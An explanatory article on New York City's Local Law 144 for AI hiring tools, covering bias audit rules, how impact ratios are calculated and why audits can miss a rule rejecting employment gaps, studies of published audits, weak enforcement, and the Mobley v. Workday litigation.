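Software that only translates or transcribes text, such as a PDF résumé converter, is outside the definition. An LLM that writes a summary for the recruiter is probably outside as well, unless the summary ends with a recommendation. So are most knockout rules, because the definition covers techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their importance, and a recruiter who sets a six-month limit on gaps has chosen both. An employer could therefore reject Dana with a fixed filter and owe no audit. If it put the same limit in an LLM's prompt, it could argue that a person had chosen the condition, but the model would still be classifying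 applicants in ways it learned from data.

The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies located in the city. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official set of questions and answers, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. An employer therefore doesn't need an audit to use an LLM to search a résumé bank and invite people to apply.

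### What employers must do

The employer or employment agency, not the software supplier, must obtain an audit, though a supplier may commission one and share it with its customers. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

An employer may not use a tool if its last audit is more than a year old. But the rule doesn't define when an updated tool becomes a new one, and a supplier can replace the LLM inside its product at any time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, while its later GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black applicants. An audit of the older model could stay on an employer's website for months after a supplier switched to the newer one.

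Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning results for real applicants. They may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Auditors may use test data only when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. A paired test with invented résumés counts as test data, so an employer with enough historical data can't submit one in place of the audit. It can still run one separately, and would need to in order to isolate the effect of an employment gap.

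The employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website, or link to one there, and keep it up for at least six months after last using the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

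Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. They can do this on their website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, which for Dana's application might be "experience, skills and education". An employer could honestly write this even if the LLM also marks down employment gaps, because the employer may not know that it does.

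The notice that employers must give candidates has to explain how to request an alternative to the tool if one is available, but the rule doesn't oblige employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a right to opt out by requesting an alternative process. A candidate can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer has 30 days to answer if it hasn't already posted this information.

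The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and for any other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day on which an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, from which Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). Failing to notify a candidate is a further violation, so the total could be higher, but they note that the law is unclear on whether violations are counted by system, by applicant or by job posting.

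### How the auditor calculates the ratios

For a tool that selects or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate:

selection rate = people in the group who move forward / people in the group who applied

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / people in the group with a score

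Either rate then gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor does this separately for men and women, for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. In the city's example, a selection tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The lowest of the 14 combined ratios is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool advanced 7 of 17. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because such small numbers are unreliable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason and the group's figures.

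The median score can be a poor stand-in for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, and the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews a third as often as men. For this reason, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, recommend measuring disparities at every point in the distribution of scores.

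Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't adopt the federal four-fifths rule. The city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit" includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer would only have to publish it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no particular action after an audit, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

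### A screener that rejects every gap and conviction

Suppose three employers each receive 500 applications from each of four groups. All three use a screener that rejects everyone with a criminal conviction or an employment gap of two years or more, and advances 60% of everyone else. The employers differ only in how many applicants in each group have such a gap or a conviction.

| | Employer A | Employer B | Employer C |
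|---|---|---|---|
| White men with a gap or conviction | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| White women | 11% | 12% | 30% |
| Black men | 11% | 36% | 8% |
| Black women | 13% | 30% | 32% |
| Selection rate, men | 54.0% | 46.8% | 56.1% |
| Selection rate, women | 52.8% | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| Lower impact ratio by sex | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Selection rate, White applicants | 54.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% |
| Selection rate, Black applicants | 52.8% | 40.2% | 48.0% |
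| Lower impact ratio by race | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Lowest ratio for a combined group | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

All three employers' screeners apply the same rule, so their audit results differ only because their applicants do. Employer A's audit looks excellent, although its screener rejected all 220 applicants with an employment gap or conviction. Employer B's audit shows a problem by race and employer C's shows one by sex, but neither would identify the cause.

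The algebra shows why the audit is so insensitive. If a share f of a group has a gap or conviction and the screener advances a share a of everyone else, the group's selection rate is a × (1 − f). The a cancels out of the impact ratio, which leaves

impact ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ is the share in the group with the fewest gaps and convictions. If f₀ is 10%, another group's ratio drops below 0.8 only when more than 28% of its members have a gap or conviction.

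Comparing the selection rates of applicants with and without gaps would immediately reveal the rule, because the rate for those with gaps is zero. The city's requirements are minimums, so an auditor can add this comparison using the dates on the résumés. Comparing applicants by criminal record is harder because the Fair Chance Act bars New York City employers from collecting that information, or rejecting anyone over it, before making an offer.

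Pooling data from several employers can hide disparities that an audit would otherwise detect. If employer B shared an audit with nine employers whose applicants resembled employer A's, the ratio for Black applicants would rise from 0.74 to 0.95. The city doesn't require the pooled employers to have used the tool for similar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in individual positions that the overall figures concealed. They criticize the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between position-level and overall results, and say its example seems to merge all the data into a single calculation.

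### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed employers to ask whether they had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

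The 95% of employers with no audit that could be found didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about employers of, for example, warehouse staff.

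The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a reason to keep bad results private, since a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This differs less from the earlier finding than it appears to, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is counted if just one is low. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In about 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group was selected less than four-fifths as often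 as White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and at least one auditor had filled in the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that audit contained no information about the tool. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula. For 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which jobs the tool had screened for.

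The most serious weakness was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. City rules forbid auditors to guess it. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If x people have an unknown race, and the tool selected s of the n people known to belong to a group, the group's true selection rate lies between

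s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but the race of 50 others is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. Under this worst-case assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the people with missing data instead had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, that share would fall to 28%.

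### How the city enforces the law

In a December 2025 report, the Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system ineffective. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to complain about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

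The department reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had largely used neither.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits, and partly accepted another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

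DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement as a result of the report, but the refusals make that less certain. Complaint-based enforcement works badly when applicants can't tell that software has rejected them. They would have to know that the employer used a covered tool before they could notice that an audit was missing.

The law appears not to have changed in 2026. In August 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed only the 2021 law and the 2023 rule, and still listed July 2023 as the upcoming start of enforcement. The City Council held a hearing on October 5 on ten bills, most of them new. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the bills define terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" too broadly and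 that some leave their standards to later rules. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes the city as moving towards firmer rules on how AI affects workers.

### Disparate impact and what the audit leaves out

No generally applicable American law protects people for having an employment gap. A rule against gaps becomes unlawful mainly through its effect on a legally protected group, and the usual challenge is a disparate impact claim. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, describes the three steps of such a claim.

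First, the applicant identifies a specific practice that appears neutral but has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. A rejected woman could point to employer C's screener, which selected women at 0.74 times the rate of men. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employer C would need its own evidence, because Guey and colleagues knew of no published study that settles how people with gaps perform once hired. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that meets the same need with less effect on women and that the employer refused to adopt. One possible alternative is a rule that counts total years of experience, regardless of when the person gained them.

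The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to deprioritize them, and the Justice Department and the EEOC went further in 2026. Applicants can still sue, and Local Law 144 does not limit that right or the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. The department that enforces the audits passes any discrimination complaint to the commission.

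Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination, but Local Law 144 uses only the sex, race and ethnicity categories that large employers report to the EEOC. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the omission of age, disability and pregnancy partly to industry lobbying. An LLM that gives lower scores to people with early graduation years has no explicit age limit like the one the EEOC alleged in the iTutorGroup case, so it is more practical to challenge the LLM's overall effect on older applicants. Courts disagree about whether the federal age law lets applicants, and not just employees, bring that kind of claim, and federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that it doesn't.

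### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on this question is Mobley v. Workday, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. He and others allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and doesn't hire the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, since they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to Workday.

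In 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other affected people can choose to join. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* describes the group as applicants over 40 whom Workday's platform had rejected since September 24, 2020. The certification is conditional, so the court could still decide that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case.

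In another ruling, on June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let the applicants pursue claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people elsewhere in the country. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the applicants had alleged a sufficient link to California because Workday designs and runs the tools there. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the applicants accuse the software of weeding out older job seekers across the country. If this theory succeeds, one state's law could apply to a supplier's decisions about applicants in states with weaker protection.

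According to the law firm FMG Law, the same ruling let disability claims proceed on the allegation that the software may use employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness. People who have been seriously ill are more likely to have gaps, so penalizing gaps could exclude them without any mention of health. This argument wouldn't fit Dana, who was caring for a parent. Someone with a caregiving gap would more likely have to argue that the penalty falls more heavily on women.

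These rulings don't establish that Workday's software discriminated. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that on a motion to dismiss, a court asks whether the applicants would have a legal claim if everything they allege were true. Bussing also thought many articles had overstated an earlier order, from March 2026. The applicants must still show with evidence that the tools put a protected group at a disadvantage. In April the case was in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, so it could bring out results by age, which Local Law 144 audits don't have to include.

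In the latest ruling in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* listing, dated July 6, 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision allowing applicants to bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She found that an appeal in the middle of the case would not move it forward. Workday can still appeal after a final judgment, and an appeals court could then side with the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta, which have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims.

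### Illinois and Colorado

Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of AI use. An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its screener's results are discriminatory, whereas Local Law 144 penalizes only a missing audit, summary or notice.

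Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI systems that make or influence important decisions, including hiring. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. The state was still considering changes after the postponement, so employers should check the current text and start date.
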